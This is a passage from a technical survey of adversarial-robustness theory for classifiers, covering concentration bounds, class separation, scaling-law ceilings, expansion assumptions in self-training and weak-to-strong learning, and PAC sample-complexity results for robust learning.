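| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.7% → 8.1% | 5.1% → 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
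| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |

At the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the region grows by about one percentage point instead of twelve. The close match on MNIST in 2019 was therefore a coincidence due to a loose estimate. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of networks' vulnerability on these datasets.

A region of images can grow very little when an ℓ∞ adversary may change each pixel by up to ε. Suppose a classifier is wrong on exactly the darkest 5% of images. The adversary can change an image's mean pixel value by at most ε, so it can cause new errors only on images that are already almost as dark. However, no learning method would produce a classifier with exactly these errors.

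### Taking the labels into account

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object to the whole approach because the concentration function ignores the labels. The search for the region that grows least may therefore pick one that any sensible classifier would classify correctly.

They illustrate this with two Gaussian classes, where the region that grows least is the far tail of one class. For a numerical example, let ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 1, and let the true label be the sign of the coordinate t along μ. A classifier with its threshold at t = 0.4 instead of 0 has an ordinary error of 2.3% and an error-region robust error of 21.6%. An error region of the same probability in the far tail grows to only 12.4%. This is a valid lower bound on the robust error of both classifiers, but it is well below the robust error of the one that learning would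 produce.

To exclude such regions, they use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If 80% of people give an image its official label, cat, and 15% call it a dog, the uncertainty is 0.35. The scale runs from 0, when everyone chooses the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had a mean uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for regions with a mean uncertainty of at least 0.17.

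With this restriction, the estimated minimum robust error for a classifier with 8% ordinary error rose from 10% to 18%. The best trained network at the time had a robust error of 34%. On these figures, ordinary error accounts for 8 of the 34 points, concentration for 2 and label uncertainty for 8, which leaves 16 unexplained.

The 18% limit is uncertain for two reasons. It covers only classifiers whose errors are as ambiguous as those of existing networks, so it might not apply to a better learner. The restricted search also uses unions of cubes, placed one at a time, instead of half-spaces. If it misses a region that grows more slowly, as the box search did in 2019, the true limit is lower.

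Zhang and Evans also had a robust network make no prediction on the most ambiguous 2% of images. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all images to 60.4% on the remaining ones. It would have risen to 60.7% if the network had failed on every excluded image. The network therefore failed on the large majority of the excluded images, but these failures account for less than 2 of its 40.5 percentage points of robust error.

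### Distances between image classes

A robust classifier certainly exists if the classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with no robust error at radius r. It computes

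fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r

for each class and predicts the class with the smallest value. For an input x in class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation of size at most r changes each value by at most 1, so f_y stays at or below 1 and the others at or above 1. The proof also shows that the classifier's scores can be smooth, since each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

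The images in standard datasets easily meet this condition. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, while an adversary with radius 8/255 can make two images identical only if they are within 0.063 of each other. Test images are at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. In SVHN, the closest training images from different classes are 0.094 apart, after Yang and colleagues removed three duplicate or very noisy images. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the data. In their experiments, the most robust networks did much better on training images than on new ones, and dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the gap for two robust training methods.

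Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns the whole distribution, while they measured only a sample. Their argument that close pairs must be rare because none appear between the training and test sets is only partly convincing. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are also far apart, even when their labels are random, so the distances alone cannot show that a robust classifier would work on new images.

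### Classes that occupy small regions

Pal and colleagues ask what a distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They place the inputs in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, at least ε from its surface. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at ℓ2 radius ε, then at least one class puts a probability of at least 1 − δ in a set of volume at most

C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. To see why, consider the inputs of the class that no attack can change. They all lie in the classifier's region for the class, further than ε from its edge. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of an expanded set, implies that removing a layer of thickness ε from any region in the ball leaves at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. This is at most exp(−nε).

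For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that share is about 5 in 10¹⁴. But the condition is weaker than it seems, because the data stay at least ε from the surface and so all lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is at most exp(−nε) times that of the whole ball. The theorem therefore adds little unless C is much smaller than the volume of the whole ball.

Concentration in small regions is also not sufficient, because two classes might occupy the same region. The positive theorem requires each class k to have a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class, with at most a share γ of the class lying within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier that assigns the label k to points near S_k, after resolving any overlaps between these neighborhoods, then has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

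One of their examples shows why the impossibility theorem for the sphere does not rule out robust classifiers for such data. Class 1 surrounds a fixed point P on the sphere, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of class 1 has no upper limit near P, so the bound by Shafahi and colleagues does not imply any minimum robust error. A classifier with its boundary at distance 0.1 has a robust error of about 5% for ε = 0.01. In high dimensions, moving the boundary out to 0.11 reduces this error almost to zero, because hardly any of class 2 is that close to P.

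*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the theory to attacks that change only a few pixels, by any amount, and turns it into a defence that uses box-shaped regions. This defence worked well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but was hard to train on more complicated datasets, so a robust classifier can exist without a practical way to find it.

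### The best trained networks and their projected ceiling

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This accuracy is an upper estimate of a network's true robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 RobustBench networks, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network among them correctly classifies 75.3% of test images under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and 93.6% without an attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists a network that reached 73.7% as first.

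For ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, Bunzel reports that 30 networks averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack and 73.1% without one. A caption gives the highest accuracy under attack as 64%, but this figure is uncertain because the corresponding caption for CIFAR-10 contradicts the main text.

The network with 73.7% robust accuracy comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. To find out how far more computation could take adversarial training, they trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the formula

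loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The constants B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network with less than a third as many parameters scored about one percentage point higher. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their own best network.

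This ceiling comes from extrapolating across roughly nine orders of magnitude, for one type of network and one training method. Other methods could have a different E, so the scaling law, unlike the theorems, cannot rule out a better classifier.

### Noisy labels and images that change their meaning

Another possible limit comes from inputs that do not determine their labels. Such inputs raise the lowest achievable ordinary error, usually called the Bayes error, above zero, and robust error can never be lower than the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10, this limit must be small. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of test images right, so noisy test labels alone can account for at most about half a percentage point of robust error. Ambiguity to people does not reliably indicate the size of this limit, since about 2% of test images have a label uncertainty above 0.7 and the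 99.5% classifier must get most of those right.

Mislabelled training images can do more damage. Xiong and colleagues include them among the properties of data that affect robust accuracy. A network that fits a wrong label misclassifies that image, and an adversary can move any correctly labelled image within ε of it to the same point. This is a failure of learning, though, and cleaner data would remove it.

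A stronger argument is that an attack can destroy the evidence for an image's label. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong and showed them to three members of the research team and to GPT-4. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. The researchers judged an attacked image invalid if fewer than two of the four participants recognized the original class and no person recognized it confidently. By this standard, 727 of the images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

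If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the ceiling from the scaling law. The agreement is suggestive but rests on three people, all from the research team. The attacks also targeted the network, not the participants, so 90.5% does not measure human robust accuracy. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

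The invalid images violate the assumption that small perturbations preserve the true label, but they do not make a robust classifier impossible under the original-label definition. One still exists for the sampled images by the separation theorem, because each attacked image is closer to its original than to any image from another class. This classifier would have to label an attacked image of a horse as a horse even when people clearly see something else. It would fail on new images only if real images of the other class also occurred that close by.

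### How much of the robust error each limit explains

The table collects the limits for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Source of the limit | Classifiers it covers | Estimated minimum robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between sampled images | All, on those images | 0% |
| Concentration, from half-spaces | Ordinary error of at least 5% | At most 6.3% |
| Concentration with label uncertainty | Ordinary error of at least 8%, with errors as ambiguous as those of existing networks | About 18% |
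| Scaling law | Adversarially trained Wide ResNets with unlimited computation and data | About 10% |

The best network in Bunzel's comparison has a robust error of 24.7%. Ordinary error accounts for 6.4 points of this and concentration for about one more, which leaves roughly 17. Ambiguous images may explain 7 or 8 of these, since label uncertainty added 8 points to the 2021 estimate and invalid images made up 7.3 points of the robust error in the 2024 experiment. That would leave about ten points that no known limit accounts for.

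There is less evidence for ImageNet. Ordinary errors make up 27 of the 53 points of robust error in the average network. Yang and colleagues measured distances on only a subset of the classes. After they set aside a few duplicates and noisy images, images from different classes in that subset were at least 0.18 apart. Class distances force errors against an adversary with radius 4/255 only if they are within 0.031, so the distances in that subset do not account for any of the remaining 26 points.

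## 2020 to 2024: expansion as an assumption that lowers the error bound

The lower bounds of 2018 depend on how much small sets expand. If an error region expands a lot, robust error is large. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, used expansion to prove an upper bound on error. If every small part of a class has many neighbours in that class, a classifier that is stable under perturbation cannot have a small, isolated set of errors, because the errors would have to extend to the neighbours.

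### Why a stable classifier cannot make just a few errors

Consider a single class, with all probabilities taken within it. Suppose that every set V containing at most a share a of the class satisfies

P(V_2ε) ≥ c · P(V)

for some factor c above 1, with ca at most 1. Let E be the set of inputs where the classifier is wrong but stable, meaning that it gives the same wrong answer everywhere within ε. If another input of the class lies within 2ε of E, its ε-ball overlaps the ε-ball of some input in E. If the classifier is stable there too, it must give the same wrong answer. Every neighbour of E is therefore either in E itself or unstable. With I for the instability within the class, c · P(E) ≤ P(E) + I, so

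P(E) ≤ I/(c − 1).

An adversary succeeds exactly on the inputs that are in E or unstable, so robust error is at most c/(c − 1) times the instability. For c = 5 and an instability of 2%, robust error is at most 2.5%.

The argument fails if E makes up more than a fraction a of the class. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but gets every other class entirely wrong. Some source of labels has to rule out such large errors.

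Expansion also gives a lower bound on robust error. If the classifier is wrong on a share p of the class, with p at most a, then at least cp of the class lies within 2ε of an error. With c = 5 and an ordinary error of 4%, robust error at radius 2ε is at least 20%.

### Data that expand and data that do not

Wei and colleagues call this condition multiplicative expansion. In their general definition, two inputs are neighbours if their perturbation sets overlap. A perturbation set may also contain the altered copies of an image made by data augmentation and everything within ε of each copy. Stronger augmentation creates more neighbours and so a larger c.

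A weaker, additive form applies only to inputs that some classifier has mislabelled. Every subset V of these inputs with probability above q must have correctly labelled neighbours in the same class whose total probability exceeds P(V) + s, for a fixed surplus s. The multiplicative form implies the additive one. Suppose 10% of a class is mislabelled and c = 5. The neighbourhood of V has probability at least 5P(V), and mislabelled inputs contribute at most 10% to it, so the correctly labelled neighbours have probability at least 5P(V) − 10%. This exceeds P(V) when P(V) is above 2.5%, so the additive form holds with q = 2.5% and s = 0.

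A Gaussian class with standard deviation σ in every direction expands. With ε = σ/2, a half-space containing 50% of the class grows to 84%, and smaller sets grow by larger factors. With ε = 1.5σ, every set containing up to 16% of the class grows at least sixfold. In high dimensions, both values of ε are again tiny compared with the distances between typical inputs. Classes produced from Gaussian vectors by a smooth generator also expand, at radii that are larger the more the generator stretches distances.

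A class with a separate cluster does not expand. If 5% of the class's inputs form a cluster further than 2ε from all the others, the neighbourhood of the cluster is the cluster itself, and a classifier can get all of it wrong while remaining perfectly stable. A training set does not expand either, because hardly any two images in it are within 2ε of each other. The assumption therefore has to concern the whole distribution.

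### Learning from a weak classifier's labels

Self-training trains a new classifier on a weak classifier's guesses, or pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues had analysed it for two Gaussian classes. The theorem of Wei and colleagues covers any distribution that satisfies the expansion assumption and any kind of classifier, including deep networks.

Let e be the error rate of the pseudo-labels and D(f) the probability that the new classifier f disagrees with them. Training minimizes

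(c + 1)/(c − 1) · D(f) + 2c/(c − 1) · I_ε(f),

so it rewards agreement with the pseudo-labels and penalizes instability. The central lemma states that the ordinary error of every classifier is at most this sum minus e. It requires that the pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of each class, and that all sets up to the size of the worst class's error rate expand by a factor of more than 3. The c in the formula is this factor or one divided by the worst class's error rate, whichever is smaller.

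For c = 5 and pseudo-labels that are wrong on 10% of each class, the lemma gives

ordinary error ≤ 1.5 · D(f) + 2.5 · I_ε(f) − 10%.

The proof is easiest to follow for a perfectly stable classifier that disagrees with 10% of the pseudo-labels. Let V be the set of inputs that both the classifier and the pseudo-labels get wrong.

1. By expansion, neighbours of V with probability at least 5P(V) − 10% have correct pseudo-labels.
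2. Because f is stable, it gives these neighbours wrong answers and so disagrees with their pseudo-labels.
3. On the wrongly labelled inputs outside V, which have probability 10% − P(V), f is right and so disagrees again.
4. Total disagreement is therefore at least 4P(V). Since it is 10%, P(V) is at most 2.5%.
5. The other errors of f are on correctly labelled inputs. These also count as disagreements, in addition to the 10% − P(V) from step 3, so their probability is at most P(V).

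The classifier's error is thus at most 5%, half that of the pseudo-labels it learned from. By the same counting, every perfectly stable classifier must disagree with at least 8% of these pseudo-labels, because reproducing the weak classifier's mistakes would also make it misclassify many of their correctly labelled neighbours.

To get the final bound, compare f with the true labelling function, which disagrees with a fraction e of the pseudo-labels. Let I* be its instability, the probability that an allowed perturbation reaches a point with a different true label. If f minimizes the objective over all classifiers, its value is no higher than that of the true function, so

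ordinary error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · e + 2c/(c − 1) · I*.

In the example, the bound is 5% + 2.5 · I*, which is lower than the pseudo-labels' error only if I* is below 2%. Even very strong expansion cannot reduce the first term to zero, because with 10% wrong labels in every class, c is at most 10 and the first term is at least 2.2%.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in which a network trained on one image dataset provided pseudo-labels for another. Adding a penalty on instability raised accuracy on all six, by between 0.3 and 19.1 percentage points, although each figure comes from a single run. In three of the tasks the pseudo-labels were wrong on more than a third of the images, so the theorem cannot explain those gains.

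They also prove a version without pseudo-labels. If every subset containing at most half of a class expands, a classifier that is stable and uses each label often enough must recover the true classes, up to a permutation of the labels. Its error is at most I* times the larger of 2 and c/(c − 1).

These results use true probabilities, which a learner can only estimate. Wei and colleagues use capacity bounds for deep networks to show that the number of unlabelled inputs needed can be polynomial in the dimension, whereas earlier methods based on nearby points needed exponentially many.

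### What this implies for robust error

The theorem is stated for ordinary error, but every unstable input already counts as a failure in its proof, so the same expression bounds robust error. In the example, robust error is also at most 5% + 2.5 · I*. The true labelling function has robust error I*, so the excess over that benchmark is at most 5% + 1.5 · I*.

The guarantee covers perturbations within radius ε, the same set used in the instability penalty. It does not extend to radius 2ε, although expansion concerns distances of up to 2ε.

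The 5% is an artefact of the proof, which uses expansion only for subsets of the mislabelled inputs, but multiplicative expansion applies to every set of up to 10% of a class. Once the classifier is known to be wrong on at most 10% of each class, the argument for small error sets applies directly, and robust error is at most 1.25 times the classifier's own instability.

The remaining problem is to make that instability small on new data, where adversarial training does poorly. Even the best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison must be unstable on at least 18% of test images, judging by the gap between its robust and ordinary error. Multiplied by 2.5, this instability alone would add 46 percentage points to the lemma's bound.

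### Inputs without pseudo-labels

A weak classifier may also leave some inputs unlabelled. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021) extended expansion to a related problem, in which correct labels spread from one part of a class to another part where the learner has no labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat wrong and missing labels together. A weak teacher labels some inputs, possibly wrongly, and a stronger student learns from them. To apply the bound of Wei and colleagues here, every unlabelled input must be counted as a mistake, so the teacher must label at least two thirds of the inputs.

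Lang and colleagues instead measure expansion from one set B to another set A. For any large enough subset U of B, the fraction of A that neighbours U must be at least c times the fraction of B that lies in U. Because c is at most 1, it is not comparable with the factor of more than 3 in the earlier theorem. The condition applies only to sets that some student in the given class could produce, such as the inputs that the student classifies correctly and on which it is stable.

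Their first bound concerns wrong pseudo-labels. Within one class, let α be the teacher's error on the inputs it labels, D the student's disagreement with the teacher on these inputs, and u the share of them on which the student is not stable enough. With c′ = c/(1 − α + cα),

student's error ≤ [ D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αu ] / (1 − 2c′α).

If the student is right and stable on many correctly labelled inputs, it must also be right on many of their wrongly labelled neighbours. For α = 10%, D = 10%, c = 0.8 and a perfectly stable student, the error bound is 4.4%.

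The second bound covers inputs without a pseudo-label. If the student gets such an input wrong, it also contradicts the teacher on the input's correctly labelled neighbours. If it gets the input right, it contradicts the teacher on the wrongly labelled neighbours. Both kinds of contradiction count towards D, so for a perfectly stable student with expansion to both kinds of neighbours,

student's error ≤ (D − cα) / ( c(1 − 2α) ),

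apart from sets too small for the expansion assumption to cover. With the same numbers this is 3.1%. Assuming expansion only to correctly labelled neighbours would give 13.9%.

### Stability on average

Both bounds also hold for students that are merely stable on average. Lang and colleagues call a student η-robust at an input if it gives a different answer on at most a fraction η of the input's neighbours. For these students, the bounds require robust expansion, which means that a set's neighbourhood must remain large even after removing any links between neighbours that together carry a fraction η of the probability weight. This condition excludes sets that reach most of their neighbours through a few rare inputs.

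If a student's answers on an input and a random neighbour differ 1% of the time, then at most 20% of inputs can fail to be η-robust for η = 5%. In the example above, this raises the first bound from 4.4% to 8.3%. A larger η would reduce the 20%, but it would also make robust expansion harder to satisfy, because if wrongly labelled inputs make up less than a fraction η of a set's neighbours, removing the links to those inputs can cut them off from the set entirely.

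This version no longer bounds robust error, because it allows every input to have an adversarial example. That is an advantage for analyzing training on pseudo-labels, because students often outperform their teachers without adversarial training.

Later work has mostly applied these bounds or proposed alternatives. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that discarding doubtful pseudo-labels lowers α but can make the labelled inputs less similar to the unlabelled ones, which undermines the bound for the latter. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) explains the student's improvement by how much its predictions differ from the teacher's, without assuming expansion. *COSMOS* (2026) assumes expansion in federated learning, where many devices train models without pooling their data.

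### Checking expansion on real data

The main difficulty is checking whether real data expand. A sample contains almost no pairs of neighbouring points, and the condition must hold for a vast number of sets. Checking the expansion of all subsets exactly is coNP-complete, so an efficient exact method probably does not exist.

Wei and colleagues used images from BigGAN, a generative network that can produce as many neighbours as needed. They trained a classifier on ten broad classes, reaching an error of 6.3%, and then searched near other generated images for ones it misclassified. For 20% of the images they found a misclassified image within an ℓ2 distance of 19.8, so the error region grew by a factor of about 3.2. Self-training then reduced the error to 4.3%, and it corrected mistakes more often when they were close to a correctly classified image.

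This is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence for the assumption. The test measured the growth of one set, while the theorem needs every subset of it to grow. A smooth generator fed with Gaussian vectors also produces expanding classes almost by construction. And the radius is very large: neighbours at a distance of 19.8 correspond to ε = 9.9, about twenty times the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet classifiers. It amounts to a root-mean-square change of 0.09 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. (The published figure of 0.024 per pixel matches the squared distance divided by the number of pixels.)

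Lang and colleagues proved that a sample is enough to estimate expansion for the sets a limited class of students can produce, if neighbours can be generated. They tested this on film reviews. The teacher labelled a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurred more often, and gave no label if they tied. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation. The neighbours were paraphrases generated by language models.

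| Reviews | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's highest error in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, unlabelled | 0.16 to correct, 0.98 to wrong labels | – | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, unlabelled | 0.75 to correct, 0.55 to wrong labels | – | 33% | 29% |

The bound correctly separates the labelled reviews where the student improved on its teacher from those where it did not. However, the values for labelled reviews match the formula with u set to zero, as if the student were stable everywhere. The search for the set that expands least was also heuristic. It trained students on different samples and took the lowest value, so the true bounds are higher if it missed a set that expands less. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training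 of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) repeated the calculation for cell nuclei in brain images and obtained a bound of 32%, compared with an observed error of 17%.

For photographs at the usual attack radii, the available measurements are unfavourable to the expansion assumption. With ε = 8/255, neighbours are up to 16/255 apart in ℓ∞ distance. At that distance, the half-space that Prescott and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 grows by a factor of only 1.4, so multiplicative expansion by more than 3 probably fails there without data augmentation. The weaker assumptions might still hold, since they only concern errors that a real classifier would make. But the region that Zhang and Evans found, which is as ambiguous as the errors of real networks, grows by a factor of only about 2.3 at a distance of 8/255.

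## 2019 to 2026: sample bounds for any distribution and perturbation set

Another line of work, which began in 2019, assumes neither expansion nor anything else about the distribution or the perturbation sets. It fixes a class of classifiers and determines how many training examples a learner needs to perform almost as well under attack as the best classifier in the class.

### PAC learning under attack

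In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner is given the hypothesis class, the perturbation set N(x) of every input x, and n random labelled examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error must be at most τ above the lowest in the class, and the same n must be enough for every distribution. In the realizable setting, some member of the class has zero robust error, so the learner's robust error must be at most τ. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. The results below concern two labels unless stated otherwise.

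The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, meaning that its classifiers can produce every possible labeling of those points. Classifiers that output +1 above some threshold on a line have d = 1, because no threshold gives +1 to the smaller of two points and −1 to the larger. Linear classifiers through the origin in D dimensions have d = D.

Without an adversary, the VC dimension d determines the sample size. Up to constant factors, the best learner needs (d + ln(1/δ))/τ examples in the realizable setting and (d + ln(1/δ))/τ² in the agnostic one. Choosing the member of the class with the fewest training errors nearly achieves these sample sizes. With an adversary, the natural counterpart is robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM), which chooses the member with the fewest *robust* errors on the sample. Adversarial training approximates robust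 ERM in practice.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust ERM can fail however many examples it has, even when d = 1. The same is true of every other proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of the class.

Suppose the learner has 100 examples, and there are 300 inputs, all with the true label +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs −1 at a single point in each chosen input's perturbation set and +1 everywhere else. These 100 points are the classifier's flaws. None of them is one of the 300 inputs, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

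The class has VC dimension 1. To shatter two points, it would need one classifier with flaws at both and another with a flaw at only the first, but no two classifiers in the class share a flaw.

Now let the data be uniform on 200 of the inputs. The classifier with all its flaws around the other 100 has no robust error, so the problem is realizable. The learner sees at most 100 of the 200 inputs in its sample. A proper learner must output a classifier with 100 flaws, and its best choice is one whose flaws all lie around unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs are among the 200, but the learner cannot tell which. Averaged over all choices of the 200, at least 50 flaws therefore lie around inputs in that set, and the average robust error is at least 25%. Every classifier in the class has zero ordinary error on these data, so only the adversary makes the problem hard.

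Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions, one for each sample size, into a single class that still has d = 1. For any proper learner of this class and any sample size, there is a realizable distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

An improper learner can handle all 300 inputs by predicting +1 everywhere, which no member of the class does. A majority vote over any three different members also predicts +1 everywhere, because at most one of them has a flaw at any given point.

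The example is extreme, with more than 10⁸¹ classifiers for a sample of 100. Robust ERM fails because the unstable regions of these classifiers can pick out any 100 of the 300 inputs, so the regions have a large VC dimension even though the classifiers have VC dimension 1. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper learner exists whenever both VC dimensions are finite, and its authors expect this condition to hold for most natural classes and perturbation sets. For linear classifiers and ℓp perturbations, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal had already shown in 2018 that robust ERM needs only about d/τ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

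### A vote that works for every class

The 2019 paper also gives an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets.

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of the sample with about d examples. This produces a pool of classifiers.
2. Add every allowed perturbation of every training example to the data. The enlarged set may be infinite, but the pool cannot distinguish most of its points, so keep one point of each kind.
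3. Apply boosting, which builds up a vote one classifier at a time and gives more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. For any weighting, the pool contains a classifier that is wrong on less than a third of the total weight. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the votes are right at every perturbation of every training example.
4. Keep a small random selection of the voters, large enough for the majority to remain right everywhere.

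The number of voters in the last step depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every pattern of answers occurs at some input. About d* random voters are enough to approximate each label's share of the full vote at all inputs at once.

Each voter comes from about d training examples, so about d·d* examples determine the final vote. A classifier that depends on so few examples, yet is right under attack on the whole sample, is likely to be right on new data too. This gives a sufficient sample size of order

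(d·d*/τ) · ln(d·d*/τ) + ln(1/δ)/τ.

For linear classifiers, d* is of the same order as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, this maximum is 2,047, and d·d* is 20,470. If we ignore the unknown constants, the leading term at τ = 1% is about 30 million, compared with 1,000 for d/τ in ordinary learning.

Montasser and colleagues did not know whether robust learning needs this many examples, but they knew that it does not require a finite VC dimension. For example, suppose the class contains every possible function, so that d is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Only the two constant functions can then have a robust error below 100%, and in the realizable setting a single example is enough to choose between them.

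### One graph for all datasets

In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) found a quantity that determines the sample size needed for each class and choice of perturbation sets. It generalizes the one-inclusion graph, a tool from ordinary learning.

In the ordinary version, the learner combines its n − 1 training inputs with the new input. Each vertex of the graph is a labelling of these n inputs that some member of the class produces, and an edge connects two labellings that differ at only one input. If the training labels leave two possible labels for the new input, the learner predicts the one from the vertex that the connecting edge points to. One can always direct the edges so that at most d of them leave any vertex. The learner therefore makes at most d errors when it predicts each of the n examples from the others. Since the examples are interchangeable,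 its expected error is at most d/n.

This argument fails against an adversary, because the learner sees a perturbed input x′ instead of a random one. Different perturbations of the same input also lead to different graphs and possibly different predictions. Montasser and colleagues therefore build one graph in advance for all inputs. Its vertices are all datasets of n labelled examples that some member of the class classifies without robust error. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation x′. The direction of the edge determines which label the learner gives x′ after seeing the n − 1 shared examples.

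For each dataset, the number of examples with at least one outgoing edge bounds the learner's leave-one-out robust errors. The best learner directs the edges to make the largest such number over all datasets as small as possible. In the realizable setting, its worst-case expected robust error with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples.

The dimension is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph always has a vertex with a count of at least n/3, no matter how one directs the edges. A class is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed is the dimension divided by τ, up to logarithmic factors. When the adversary may replace any input with any other, two datasets that share an example cannot have opposite labels anywhere, so the graph has no edges for n > 1 and the dimension is at most 1.

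The 2022 paper also shows that a learner sometimes has to know the perturbation sets of inputs outside its sample. Suppose the inputs come in triples. Every classifier in the class labels the first input +1 and the second −1, but the third can have either label. In each triple, a coin toss decides whether the adversary can turn the first or the second input into the third. A learner that knows all the outcomes needs no examples, but one that knows them only for the triples in its sample has an expected robust error of at least 1/6 for some set of outcomes, even with a very large sample. This limit applies to adversarial training, which uses only the perturbation sets of its training examples. However, the class has infinite VC dimension because the third input in each triple can have either label, so the result does not rule out that such learners can succeed when d is finite.

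For a class of finite VC dimension d, the best known upper bound on the new dimension was still about d·d*. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that one can always direct the edges so that the count is at most a constant times d.

### Bagging robust classifiers

In 2026 two preprints showed that the factor d* is unnecessary. The earlier one is by Montasser (2026), *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. It uses bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. To produce each voter, the algorithm picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs robust ERM on them. With about d* + ln(1/δ) voters, the majority vote in the realizable setting has a robust error of order

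(d + ln(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10 and τ = 1%, the term that was 30 million in the earlier bound is now 1,000, again without constants.

Voting works because it changes the order of a maximum and an average. Let f_S be the classifier that robust ERM learns from a random sample S. Its expected robust error is an average over samples of a worst case over perturbations, since the adversary can choose a different perturbation for each classifier. This average need not fall as n grows, as the class with flaws shows. To defeat a vote, the adversary must instead find a single perturbation at which many classifiers are wrong. The relevant quantity is

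a(x, y) = max over x′ in N(x) of P( f_S(x′) ≠ y ).

In the example with 300 inputs, each classifier has flaws around many inputs, but any particular x′ is a flaw of at most one classifier. If different samples lead to different classifiers, a is therefore small. Montasser proves that a is small for most inputs in general:

1. Before drawing the sample, fix a rule φ that assigns one allowed perturbation φ(x) to each input x.
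2. Against this rule, robust learning becomes ordinary learning. The functions f(φ(x)) form a class of VC dimension at most d, and robust ERM is right at φ(x) for every training example.
3. A known bound for ordinary learning now applies. The mean over new examples of the *square* of P( f_S(φ(x)) ≠ y ) is at most c·d/n, with the same constant c for every φ.
4. Let φ(x) be the perturbation at which f_S is most likely to be wrong. This choice depends on the distribution but not on the sample, so the bound still holds, and the mean of a² is at most c·d/n.
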